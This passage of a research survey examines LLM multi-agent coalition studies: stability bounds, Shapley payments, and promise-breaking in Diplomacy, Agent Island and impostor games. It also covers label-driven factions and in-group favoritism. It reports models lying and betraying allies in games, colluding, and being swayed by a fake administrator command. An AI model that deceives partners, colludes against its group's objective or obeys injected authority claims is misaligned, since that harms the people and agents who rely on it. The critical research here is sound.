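where M is the number of decisions, K is the number of close ones, q is the consistency on the easy ones, and γ is the probability that consistent agents reach a stable structure. With the reported values p = 0.86, K = 5, M = 15, q = 0.98 and γ = 0.90, the bound is 0.47 × 0.82 × 0.90 = 0.35. The observed rate of 73.2% satisfies it, but so would any rate from 35% to 100%. Guo and colleagues also estimated γ from the experiment itself. Their theoretical minimum for γ is 0.38, which lowers the bound to about 0.14.

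Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the decisions are independent. Guo and colleagues call this a simplification, and it is doubtful here because the six agents ran on three models and read similar prompts. If their lapses coincided as much as possible, all 15 decisions would be consistent in 86% of episodes, and the bound would rise to 0.77. If the lapses never coincided, that share would be only 10% and the bound 0.09. Without assuming independence, the theorem guarantees only 9%. The high observed rate may mean that lapses tend to cluster in the same episodes, or that many inconsistent answers do no harm to the coalition structure.

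### Testing stability in 2,400 episodes

In each episode, the six agents sorted themselves into coalitions to answer one question. Each round, every agent saw the current coalitions and considered whether to move, and at most one moved. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, and it counted as unstable if this hadn't happened after 30 rounds. Guo and colleagues ran 400 episodes with each of six methods, using each of 200 questions twice. They set the temperature to zero, so the second run of a question may add little new information.

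In the paper's own method, Coalition-of-Thought, the agent follows a fixed series of steps before stating a preference. It lists each member's capabilities, looks for complementary skills, estimates performance and considers coordination overhead. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the agent is only told to reason step by step, and self-consistency takes a majority vote over several such chains. In the greedy method, each agent joins whichever coalition offers it the largest immediate share.

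| Method | Episodes ending in a stable structure (%) | Accuracy of coalitions' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 28.3 | 0.58 |
| Standard prompt | 41.8 | 0.72 |
| Greedy matching | 52.1 | 0.69 |
| Chain of thought | 58.4 | 0.75 |
| Self-consistency | 62.7 | 0.77 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2 | 0.81 |

Guo and colleagues judged stability by asking each agent whether it would prefer any other coalition, or being alone, to its current one. They asked each question three times and took the majority answer. The 73.2% is the share of episodes in which all agents said they would stay, though some could still have gained by leaving. Under the value formula, only the structure with every agent alone would be stable, and a greedy method that followed the formula would always reach it.

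The result for random assignment is suspiciously high. A six-agent structure passes the stability check only if all of roughly 30 comparisons favor staying. If the random groups faced this check, their agents must often have preferred whatever coalition they were placed in. The prompt labels the two options "current" and "candidate", and a model biased toward "current" would make almost any structure look stable. Swapping the labels in half of the queries would show how much of the 73.2% comes from this bias.

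Guo and colleagues argue that consistency matters more for stability than the quality of an agent's judgment, which they measured by how well its preferences matched the value formula. Across the five methods with preference data, consistency predicts the stability rate almost perfectly. But consistency and quality correlate above 0.99, so five data points are too few to separate their effects. Consistency is also close to stability by construction, since both come from asking agents repeatedly which coalition they prefer.

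Groups running only on Claude reached a stable structure more often than mixed groups (81.2% of episodes against 73.2%) but answered less accurately (0.74 against 0.81). A designer who wants correct answers may have to accept agents that keep changing partners.

Coalition-of-Thought produced a stable structure less often in larger groups, falling from 82.3% of episodes with four agents to 64.8% with eight and 57.2% with ten. Ten agents took 28.3 rounds on average to converge, so if the 30-round limit still applied, some of the unstable episodes may only have run out of time. Ten agents also have far more possible structures to search than four, and only one agent moves per round.

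All three models date from early 2024 and are several generations old. Guo and colleagues expect newer models to be more consistent and therefore form more stable coalitions, but did not test this.

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), reports the same 73.2%, 58.4% and 41.8%. It is not independent confirmation, because Guo is the paper's first author and Yiu, who supervised the thesis, is a co-author. The thesis attributes the figures to games with 4, 8 and 16 agents, whereas the paper reports six agents. It also gives a different guarantee, that n agents reach Nash stability with probability at least 1 − nε − η, where ε is the probability that an agent makes a mistake within the few steps it can plan ahead, and η is the probability that planning so few steps is not enough. The thesis gives ε as 0.157 for GPT-4, which makes the bound negative for seven or more agents,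 so it guarantees nothing for groups of 8 or 16.

Elsewhere in the thesis, Guo argues that an LLM agent's preferences depend on its prompt, so the same model may rank two outcomes in opposite orders under different prompts. Any claim that a coalition is stable would then hold only for particular prompt wording. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) presents a newer model of coalition formation, but it does not resolve this problem because its results come from a synthetic simulation and it leaves tests with real LLM agents to a later study.

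### Whether joining creates any value

None of the six methods had every agent answer alone, so we cannot tell from the accuracy figures whether the coalitions were worth forming. Sun, Wang and colleagues (*The Collaboration Tax*, 2026) compared pairs of LLMs with single ones on 32 puzzles, including finding paths and assigning items under constraints. They chose puzzles that one LLM can usually solve when it has all the information, then split that information between the two LLMs in each pair so that neither half was enough.

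In one experiment, a single LLM saw the whole puzzle, answered it and had one chance to revise. Two copies of the same LLM each saw half the puzzle and could exchange up to 50 rounds of messages. The collaboration tax is the single LLM's average score minus the pair's. Among eleven models from seven providers, the weakest lost roughly half of their solo score when working in pairs, and more capable models lost less. Every model lost the most on spatial puzzles and the least on puzzles with constraints.

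Many of the failures came from poor communication. Agents stated facts that neither had received, failed to ask for what they lacked, answered before combining the two halves, or accepted a partner's answer without checking it. Adding instructions against all four habits recovered about 38% (±14 percentage points) of the loss, so at least part of it is avoidable without better models.

Sun and colleagues also paired a weak model, GPT-4.1 nano, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in both speaking orders. The six mixed pairs scored between 0.71 and 0.76. Two copies of the weak model scored 0.35, while two copies of a strong one scored between 0.80 and 0.93. These same-model scores are the scores of pairs, although Sun and colleagues call them the value of each member alone. The scores still show a conflict over partners, because the weak model gains a great deal from a strong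 partner, while the strong model would do better with a copy of itself. Guo and colleagues' two-agent example has no Nash-stable structure for much the same reason.

LLM agents may still do better together than alone, because the tax compares a pair with one LLM that has all the information. That comparison is relevant to a designer who could give everything to a single agent. An agent that holds only half of a puzzle cannot reliably solve it, and may gain from a partner even if they communicate badly. A value function therefore has to specify what each agent knows and can do when it is alone. The experiment also covers only pairs. A group of ten has 45 pairs who could misunderstand each other, but also more agents who could catch a mistake.

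### Dividing a gain among fixed partners

The members of a coalition have to divide the value it creates. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a game in which one agent can pull a lever, losing 1, to let another escape and gain 10. Together they gain 9, but an agent that considers only its own payoff will not pull the lever. The agent that escapes can fix this by sharing its gain, and the Shapley value is one way to set the share.

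The Shapley value pays each agent its average contribution. Imagine that N agents join a team one after another, in every possible order, and record how much agent i adds to the team's reward R when it arrives:

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (N − |C| − 1)! / N!] · [R(C ∪ {i}) − R(C)]

The sum is over every set C of agents that could arrive before i, and the first bracket is the fraction of arrival orders in which exactly the agents in C arrive before i. In the lever game, each agent adds 0 if it arrives first and 9 if it arrives second, so each should get 4.5. The agent that escapes therefore gives 5.5 to the other agent.

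In the Shapley-Coop workflow, agents negotiate payments while they work and settle the final amounts afterward. Hua and colleagues tested it on the lever game with agents running on DeepSeek-V3. The agents cooperated only occasionally with ordinary negotiation, but with the full workflow they cooperated and received payoffs close to the Shapley values.

Shapley-Coop was also tested in a game in which four heroes fight a monster. A hero earned 2 points for attacking but only 0.5 for healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attacks, although the team needed all three. Agents using ordinary negotiation attacked too much and rarely protected one another, while those using Shapley-Coop shared the job of drawing attacks. In a simulated software company with six roles, the rewards mostly fell within or close to the range suggested by a measure of each role's work. A large exception was the chief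 technology officer on a simple calculator project, who received 25% of the reward for a measured contribution of 5 to 12%.

In all these tests, the teams were fixed from the start, so no agent could leave for a better team or start a rival one. The results therefore show how partners share a gain, but little about which partners agents would choose.

A fair division may not keep a group together. In the majority game, the Shapley value gives each agent one third, but any two can leave and take half each. In another game, agent 3 can earn 1 unit with either agent 1 or agent 2, but agents 1 and 2 earn nothing without it. The Shapley value gives agents 1 and 2 one sixth each and agent 3 two thirds. Agents 1 and 3 together receive five sixths, but could earn the whole unit as a pair. The only division in the core gives everything to agent 3, because agents 1 and 2 can always undercut each other.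 As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains, the Shapley value reflects what an agent contributes on average, while the core reflects what it can insist on. Shapley values can also lie in the core, as the payments of 14.67, 14.67 and 6.67 do in the warehouse game.

Hua and colleagues' method of estimating contributions after a task also has a problem. Their printed formula uses an agent's contribution to the full team in place of its contribution to each possible smaller team. The weights add up to 1, so the result is the full team's reward minus the reward without that agent. In the majority game, every agent would get 0, because the other two can win without it. In the lever game, each would get 9, twice what there is to share. A true Shapley value for four heroes requires the rewards of all 15 possible teams, and a single battle fought by all four gives only one of them. Running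 the smaller teams too would supply the missing rewards and show whether any of those teams could do better by leaving.

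## Alliances made and broken in games and negotiations

When agents can leave their partners, an observer usually has to infer who is allied with whom. In a game with repeated votes, two agents who vote against the same player three times in a row look like allies. If one then votes against the other, the alliance has lasted three rounds. If that agent later votes with someone else, it has changed partners. Researchers can count votes cast together, rounds an alliance lasts, changes of partner and promises kept.

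Counts of how often two players vote against the same player need a chance baseline. If seven players each vote at random against one of the others, any given pair picks the same target with probability 5/36, or 14%. There are 21 pairs, so about three will agree in the first vote by chance. With only three players left, the probability rises to 25%, so allies can seem to grow more loyal as the group shrinks even if nobody coordinates.

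LLM agents sometimes vote almost at random. *SocialGrid* (2026) describes a game in which five crewmates try to identify two impostors. Crewmates who had not personally seen anything incriminating voted for an impostor 32.8% of the time, about the one in three expected from guessing. An agent's vote may also differ from what it privately believes. In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) put questions to copies of each agent's conversation after every public statement, so the questioning did not affect the game. The answers can help show whether two agents who vote together trust each other or merely suspect the same player.

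Agents can form alliances without exchanging messages, so a count of promises would miss some alliances. In 2022 Meta AI built Diplodocus, an agent for a version of the board game Diplomacy that forbids messages. A player interviewed in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recalls that its opening moves committed it so fully to its preferred ally that they amounted to a proposal.

### Promises in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centers. A player needs 18 to win, so at most one can succeed. Each turn, the players negotiate and then give orders simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including another player's, which strengthens that unit's attack or defense. Players need allies to advance, but Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics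 of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* that their agreements are not binding.

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) wrote software that lets an LLM play full-press Diplomacy, the version with messages, without special training. In their benchmark, the model under test always played France, and a small model, Devstral-Small, played the other six powers. Each turn had three rounds of negotiation, and games ended by 1925 on the game's calendar. Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises four models made over eight games each.

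An instance of GPT-4o read France's messages and sorted the promises into four kinds. Defensive promises were mostly pacts not to attack, neutrality promises were to stay out of a conflict, offensive promises were to attack jointly, and support promises were to back another player's units. If there were several possible promises, Duffy and colleagues kept the one in which GPT-4o had the most confidence. A second instance compared the promise with France's next orders. The table gives the percentage of promises broken. The last column combines the four rates, weighted by how often each model made each kind of promise.

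| Model | Defense | Neutrality | Offense | Support | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 34 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 | 44 |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 | 46 |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 | 51 |

All four models broke 60 to 78% of their promises to attack or give support, but kept most of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues infer that the models have some understanding of strategic trade-offs, since they keep the easy promises and break the ones that would most limit their freedom.

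A simpler explanation is that an agent can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas a promise of support requires a correct order for the right unit at the right time. In the preprint by Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), the instructions to the second judge list failure to provide promised support as a way of breaking a promise. The preprint also reports that LLMs rarely used support orders and often got them wrong. The list of possible orders given to agents left out support for other players' units, and the prompt told agents to work out those orders themselves. Between 6 and 14% of all orders were invalid. Under its original prompt, Mistral-Small also ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, and a unit that holds cannot join a promised attack.

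The definition of a promise was also broad. The first judge's instructions treated conditional offers and phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as promises. If France proposes a joint attack and calls it off because the ally declines, the proposal can count as a broken promise. The reliability check would not reveal this problem, because all three judges were GPT-4o at different temperatures. They agreed on 84% of 50 messages (0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance), which shows how consistently GPT-4o labels messages but not whether people would label them the same way.

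Duffy and colleagues could separate lies from mistakes because, after each negotiation, the agent wrote a private summary of the moves it had agreed to and whether it intended to carry them out. An agent that promised support, wrote that it would not give it and then attacked had lied, while one that intended to give support but issued an invalid order had made a mistake. Separate counts of lies and mistakes would be much more informative about betrayal than the combined rate is.

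Broken defensive promises are better evidence of betrayal, because breaking a pact not to attack usually requires attacking. The models also differ most on these promises, with Kimi-K2 breaking 49.3% and Gemini 18.9%. A model's overall rate of broken promises partly reflects which kinds it makes. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were offensive, compared with 5.4% of Mistral-Small's. If both had made all four kinds equally often, their overall rates would have been 53% and 52%.

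In one game, Kimi-K2 as France threatened Italy with war unless it pulled back two armies. Italy complied, but France later invaded, after noting in its private diary that its army in Tuscany was well placed to threaten Italy. In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against OpenAI's o3 as Russia. Turkey gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire although it could have defended itself, and was still passing intelligence to Russia as Russia eliminated it. Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2 dominates weak opponents and submits to strong ones. That may be right, but the two games also differed in the country Kimi-K2 played and its position on the board.

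The agents also rated their relationships on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. Most ratings began neutral and moved toward the extremes. Agents that gained many supply centers increasingly rated everyone else as an enemy, while the others' ratings of them stayed closer to neutral. Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek gave the same rating they received in 60 to 70% of their relationships, but in more than 40% of its relationships, GPT-4o gave a lower rating than it received. An alliance length calculated from one agent's ratings may therefore be for an alliance that its partner did not recognize.

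Close relationships may also lower an agent's score. When Duffy and colleagues ran the benchmark without messages, o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, but with messages the margin was only 0.65. They suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its friends. Only the larger margin was statistically significant, and they do not report whether the two margins differ significantly.

Alliances can shift for reasons that have little to do with interests. In a separate experiment, Mistral-Small played the other six powers, which all considered Turkey an enemy, and Turkey had one negotiation phase to change their minds. Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness achieved little, and lies succeeded in 11% of attempts. A message posing as a compulsory command from an administrator, which the powers should have ignored, succeeded in 31%.

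The four models in the promise analysis date from 2025, and Duffy and colleagues report no human rate for comparison. Li and colleagues studied human games but measured negotiation tactics instead of promise-keeping. Players who discussed specific moves or built rapport tended to gain supply centers in the same year, though the correlations were weak (0.24 and 0.20). The correlations may also arise because players in strong positions have more people to talk to. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) hypothesizes that agents trained on such games increasingly recruit allies by pointing to a common enemy as training progresses.

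### Agent Island

In Murphy's *Agent Island* (2026), a game modeled on the television show *Survivor*, seven LLM agents compete under anonymous names. Each of the first five rounds begins with private talks. In random order, each remaining player chooses another to exchange messages with. The players then make public pitches for staying in the game and vote privately to remove someone. The player with the most votes leaves, with ties broken at random. All players, including those already out, learn who left and update their memories.

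After the fifth round, the two finalists make a last pitch, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. If a player betrays an ally to survive a round, that ally may therefore vote against it in the final. But because votes are private, the ally may not know who betrayed it.

Murphy rates the LLMs with a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each LLM i a skill λᵢ and assumes that

Pr(i wins) = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

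where the sum covers all seven players. An LLM with a skill of 5.64, playing against six with a skill of 1, should win 5.64/11.64 = 48% of the time. All skills start from an expected value of 1, and the estimate gives more credit for beating strong opponents than weak ones. Only the winner counts, so finishing second earns no more than leaving first. The ratings come from 999 games with 49 LLMs, including these:

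| LLM | Estimated skill | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.64 | 68 of 152 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.10 | 77 of 249 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.86 | 69 of 249 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.52 | 68 of 254 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.07 | 58 of 268 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.81 | 21 of 199 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 0.26 | 2 of 52 |

GPT-5.5 is clearly ahead of the second-ranked LLM, but readers cannot tell from a high rating how an LLM wins. It might keep its allies to the end, betray them without their noticing, or write a better final pitch. The published game logs include the private messages, votes and stated reasons, so researchers could measure how long alliances lasted and which LLMs ended them.

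Murphy used the logs to test whether jurors favor finalists from their own provider, meaning the company that made the LLM. The analysis covers games with finalists from two different providers and adjusts for some providers' finalists being more popular overall. Jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist that shared their provider (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). The preference was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists, 10.4 for Google, 7.5 for xAI and 3.7 for Anthropic. Only OpenAI's estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, although Murphy describes the effect as concentrated among OpenAI, Google and xAI.

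A preference of 8.3 points has a modest effect on a single game. If four jurors vote at random and the fifth favors a finalist by that much, the finalist's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 53%. The effect grows with each additional juror from the finalist's provider, and 11 of the 49 LLMs are OpenAI's. Murphy acknowledges that the rating model assumes an LLM's skill does not depend on who else is playing. Same-provider votes may therefore have raised the ratings of OpenAI's LLMs, though they do not easily explain why GPT-5.5 is so far ahead of OpenAI's other LLMs.

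The players had anonymous names, so this preference is not necessarily loyalty. LLMs from one company may write in a similar style and find that style persuasive, or they may judge good play by similar standards. They may also have formed alliances in the private talks and rewarded their allies in the final vote. Rewriting every final pitch in the same neutral style before the vote would test whether style explains the preference.

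### Voting in the Impostor Game

*Who's the Impostor?* (Fu) uses a shorter game with four players. Three receive the same secret word, and the impostor receives a related one. The players describe their words and then vote on who the impostor is. Across 90,720 games with nine models, impostors' win rates ranged from 27.8% to 69.0%. Teams did worse in the "team-aware" version of the game than in the "team-blind" one, even though the team-aware version gave them more information.

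Fu's main claim about coalitions is that an agent's position in the network of votes best explains its influence. "Coalition efficiency" and "centrality" have a correlation of about 0.87. The abstract defines neither term, and the definitions matter because votes determine both the network and the outcome.

Suppose an agent's centrality is the number of other players who vote for the same target, and its efficiency is how often the group votes that target out. These measures would correlate even if nobody coordinated or persuaded anyone. If four players vote at random, with no self-votes and random tie-breaking, the correlation is 0.76. The group votes out an agent's target 6% of the time when no other player votes for it, 83% when one does, and 100% when two do.

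Fu may have used other definitions, but any two measures calculated from the same votes are likely to have some of this problem. A correlation of 0.87 would therefore be weak evidence of influence unless it clearly exceeded the correlation from random votes. Fu could also calculate each model's centrality in half of the games and its efficiency in the other half. If the two were still correlated, that would show that some models regularly end up on the winning side, though perhaps only because they are good at spotting the impostor. To show influence, an experimenter would have to change one agent's vote or message and see whether the others' votes change.

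### Negotiating a coalition agreement

Political parties can also betray each other in negotiations, but an agent that gives way too easily simulates a party poorly too. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) argue that LLMs trained to be neutral and helpful cannot hold a partisan position for long, and that a role assigned in a prompt is too fragile. They simulated the negotiations after the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, where the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld formed a government.

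Each party's agent was a version of Gemma 3 (27B) trained on that party's manifesto. The agent first learned to answer citizens' questions as the party would. It then trained on pairs of answers, learning to prefer a partisan answer to one that was noncommittal or argued from an opposing ideology. During the negotiations, it could look up passages in its manifesto. A fourth agent, the formateur, drafted the agreement over four rounds on each of 22 policy areas. The formateur used N-VA's trained model but was instructed to act as a neutral broker. In early tests, an untrained formateur had favored the moderate parties.

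Van Mulders and colleagues ran their simulation three times and used another LLM to compare each resulting provision with the agreement the parties actually signed. On average, 9.9% of the provisions had an equivalent in the real agreement, 35.9% matched in part, and 54.2% were absent. The share of full matches was highest in education, at 23.2%, and was 1.1% in finance. The agents often chose the right theme but invented a budget, percentage or deadline. The study leaves to future work a comparison with agents that are only prompted, so its results do not show how much the partisan training helped.

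Provisions that had survived intact from a manifesto fully matched the real agreement in 13.9% of cases, compared with 4.0% for those that appeared in the negotiations without any source. This difference is useful for spotting inventions, but it does not show that the agents negotiated as the parties did. The real parties also drew on their manifestos, so a random selection of manifesto promises might match the agreement just as well. Grading the manifestos themselves would provide that baseline. The comparison also measures only how much of the simulated agreement was real, not how much of the real agreement the simulation found. A model released in 2025 may also have read about the 2019 agreement during its original training.

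Van Mulders and colleagues also scored each party's influence by giving it 3 points for a provision that survived intact, 2 for a weakened one and 1 for a share in a compromise. N-VA received 40.0% of the points, CD&V 31.8% and Open Vld 28.2%. N-VA came first in all three runs, but this may be partly because the formateur, which wrote the drafts, ran on N-VA's model.

The simulated shares lie between equal thirds and the parties' shares of the coalition's seats, which were 50%, 27% and 23%. Seats may be the wrong benchmark, because the coalition needed all three parties. They held 35, 19 and 16 of the parliament's 124 seats, for a total of 70, and a majority takes 63. The coalition would have lost its majority if any one party had left, so each party had a veto, which is an argument for equal influence.

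In *Digital Pantheon*, the partners were fixed from the start, as in Hua and colleagues' tests, and none of the three parties could walk out or approach a fourth. The paper therefore does not simulate how a coalition forms, despite its subtitle.

### From games to cooperative work

All the Diplomacy agents were trying to win a game that only one of them could win. The system prompt sets "world domination" as the goal and tells agents to expand aggressively, and the instructions for giving orders add that anything short of 18 supply centers is not enough. Duffy and colleagues nevertheless describe their standard prompts as minimal and intended to avoid biasing behavior. Keeping every promise to its neighbors would conflict with an agent's instructions.

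The prompt in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly tells agents that messages are not binding and that they may act differently from their stated intentions. In the two-player war game of *Age of LLM* (2026), agents accepted only one of 14 peace offers. Peace ended the match as a draw worth 1 point, while a win was worth 3. If a loss is worth nothing, an agent should refuse peace whenever it believes its chance of winning is above one third. A refusal therefore reflects confidence, or simply an understanding of the scoring, and is weak evidence of how warlike the model is.

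In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) chose a game of hidden impostors because they had found it "surprisingly hard" to make LLMs deceive without forcing a situation or persona on them. They describe the resulting deception as a consequence of the game's objectives. The game is therefore well suited to studying how LLMs deceive, but poorly suited to estimating how often they would do so elsewhere.

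A broken promise in a game is weak evidence of whether a model is dependable at work if dependable and undependable models play the game similarly. Suppose, for illustration, that models that are dependable at work would break 60% of their support promises in Diplomacy and undependable ones would break 75%. Seeing a model break one promise would then raise the probability that it is undependable from 50% to 56%. Even a long record of such promises would be useful only if researchers had already measured the same models at work and knew that the two rates differ.

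Win rates are a poor measure of conduct. In more than 8,700 games of Among Us with 21 model families, Mirakhor (2026) found that ratings based on wins reflected how well crewmates detected impostors but did not reflect the impostors' deception at all. Agent Island's ratings also come only from wins, so a company choosing an LLM for a team could not use them to tell whether a model won as a trusted partner or by betraying its allies.

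The games show that these LLMs can break promises, and that they sometimes plan to do so in private notes. That ability could matter at work if the incentives were similar, for example if several agents reported to one manager and only the best performer kept its job. Single games may exaggerate the temptation to betray, because a traitor in Agent Island gets a new name and new opponents in the next game. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), by contrast, agents remember one another from earlier games.

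Mistakes may carry over to cooperative work more readily than betrayal does. An agent that promises a colleague tested code and then forgets it, or delivers something unusable, causes trouble even if it meant well. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, where partners shared a goal, many failures came from poor communication. If most of the broken support promises in Diplomacy were failed or forgotten orders, they would be a reason to check an agent's work but not to suspect its motives.

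An experimenter could test why LLMs break promises in Diplomacy by keeping the map, messages and orders and changing only the goal. In one version a single power would win, and in another all the powers would share a score for the supply centers they defend together. The game would also need a new name, since LLMs may have read that Diplomacy players are expected to betray one another. A model that kept its promises only in the shared version would be responding to the incentives. A model that failed to deliver support even in the shared version would probably be incompetent or careless, and one that kept attacking its allies for no gain would be a bad choice for any team.

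## Factions and collusion inside a group

A faction is a coalition held together by a shared label or identity. Collusion is coordination by some agents for an aim that conflicts with the objective set for the whole group. Either can occur without the other. On a programming team, for example, agents that run on the same company's model might form a faction and check one another's code first. If they find their bugs sooner as a result, the whole project benefits, so they are not colluding. Two agents who share no label but privately agree to leave the hardest tasks to their colleagues are colluding without being a faction.

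A developer who hides labels may keep factions from forming, but will not stop two agents from finding a shared interest.

### Splitting along a label

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents split along labels when they have nothing to gain by it. They formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five model families, such as Gemma and Qwen. Each round, every agent cast a vote and sent it with a short message to two others of its choice. In the Exclusion game, the agents voted on whom to remove. With twelve agents, the first removal took eight votes, and the group won if it shrank to the size of its smallest family within 20 rounds. All agents, including those removed, won or lost together.

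Del Giudice and colleagues tested three versions of the groups. In one, agents saw no labels. In another, each agent saw its own model family and everyone else's. In the third, the researchers shuffled the labels so that every agent's was false. Two Qwen agents might read that they belonged to different families, and a Qwen agent and a Gemma agent that they belonged to the same one. Under these false labels, agents that recognized their own kind by writing style would still side with agents running on the same model, while agents that relied on labels would side with those carrying the same false one.

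To find out who sided with whom, Del Giudice and colleagues counted how often an agent's vote matched the vote it had just received from another agent. An algorithm then divided the group into clusters with many such matches. Adjusted mutual information measures how well the clusters fit a given division of the agents, with 0 for a chance fit and 1 for a perfect one. These are the averages over 50 Exclusion games with twelve agents, three from each family:

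| What the agents saw | Fit with visible labels | Fit with true families |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | – | 0.05 |
| True families | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| False families | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| One color per true family | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Shuffled colors | 0.75 | −0.01 |

The clusters followed false labels almost as closely as true ones. Color labels split the models at least as strongly in this game, so the reputations of particular companies cannot explain the split. The models predicted text from their own family slightly better, whatever the labels, but this did not determine whom they sided with. In Agent Island, by contrast, jurors slightly favored finalists from their own provider even though they saw no labels.

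The clusters fitted the true families noticeably better in one Exclusion setting, with a score of 0.29. These groups had nine agents from families of four, three and two. With those family sizes, giving every agent a false label means giving all members of at least one family the same label, so the grouping by false label overlaps with the grouping by true family.

Labels also made the groups less effective. With twelve agents, true labels lowered the success rate in Exclusion by 39% and raised the amount of text agents generated by 35%. In a Leader Election game, where nine of the twelve had to vote for the same candidate, labels lowered the success rate by 14% and raised the number of rounds by 46%. Labeled groups that elected a leader to answer difficult science questions gave 11% fewer correct answers. With 25 agents, no labeled group won at Exclusion, and only 8 of 100 unlabeled groups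 did.

These clusters are factions only in a loose sense, because their members had no separate gain to share. Exclusion may also encourage the split, because agents must agree on someone to remove without any information about merit, and a visible label is the most obvious difference between the candidates. The target size also allows exactly one family of three to survive intact. Leader Election lacks this feature, and its fit with true labels was only 0.31. A version in which every agent had a different color would show whether the damage comes from the shared label or from having any extra detail in the prompt.

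### When favoritism has a cost

Agents in these games could side with their own label without losing anything themselves. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested what happens when favoring the group means giving up points the agent could keep. Eight agents, divided into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold, played ten rounds. Each round, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In one version it had to give away all ten points, and in the other it could keep as many as it liked. Chen then gave each agent a series of separate decisions, with or without the record of the ten rounds.

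Favoritism is the number of points given to the agent's own group minus the number given to the other, so an 8–2 split counts as 6. The label effect is the favoritism that visible labels add when the agent has no record to consult. The history effect is what the record adds when the labels are visible. Chen ran fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, including these:

| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
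|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Chen concludes that earlier experiments found large label effects mainly because agents gave up nothing by favoring their own group. When favoritism does require a sacrifice, Chen concludes, agents favor their group because they have seen its members favor one another. This favoritism extended to strangers who had the group's label.

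Part of this pattern comes from measuring favoritism in points, because an agent that keeps some points has fewer to divide unequally. In one variant of the costly prompt, agents kept about four points and showed a label effect of about 2.6, so they split the other six roughly 72 to 28. GPT-4.1 mini's costless effect of 6.23 corresponds to a split of 81 to 19. The bias therefore fell much less as a share of the points given away than it did in raw points.

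The history effect has the opposite problem, because most models gave away more points when they had a record. An agent that gives 3 points to its own group and 1 to the other has a favoritism score of 2. If it gives 6 and 2, the score doubles to 4, although its own group still receives three quarters of the points.

Chen's scripted histories are stronger evidence. When the history showed both groups treating everyone equally, favoritism was close to zero. When it showed the agent's own group favoring the other group, all fifteen OpenAI models also favored the other group. Generosity alone could not reverse the direction of favoritism. Chen also tested group membership against individual behavior by presenting a stingy member of the agent's own group and a generous outsider. Eleven of the fifteen models favored the outsider, and the four smallest favored their own group.

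The newest models look impartial, but this may depend on which other models are in the group. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. All eight agents ran on Astra, so the record contained no favoritism to copy. Astra responded strongly when Chen supplied a record of two groups favoring their own members, so it might take sides in a group that includes other models. Prompt wording also matters for weaker models. A plain-prose version of the prompt lowered GPT-4.1 mini's history effect from 3.77 to −0.10, although nine stronger models showed an effect above 2 under every wording.

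Chen's results suggest that the splits in Exclusion might shrink if agents lost something by siding with others who share their label. The splits might not disappear, because Exclusion lasts many rounds and agents can see their own side voting together.

### Whose answers an agent accepts

Labels can also affect what an agent believes. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave a model a question along with seven answers attributed to other participants, all of them the same wrong answer. They counted how often the model gave up the answer it had chosen alone and adopted the wrong one. The seven participants never interacted with the model, so this is a test of one agent's response to a group and not of a group. The averages cover twelve models and nine tasks:

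| Labels | Wrong answers accepted from own group (%) | Wrong answers accepted from other group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary colors | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| AI and human | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Model family | 16.4 | 6.9 |

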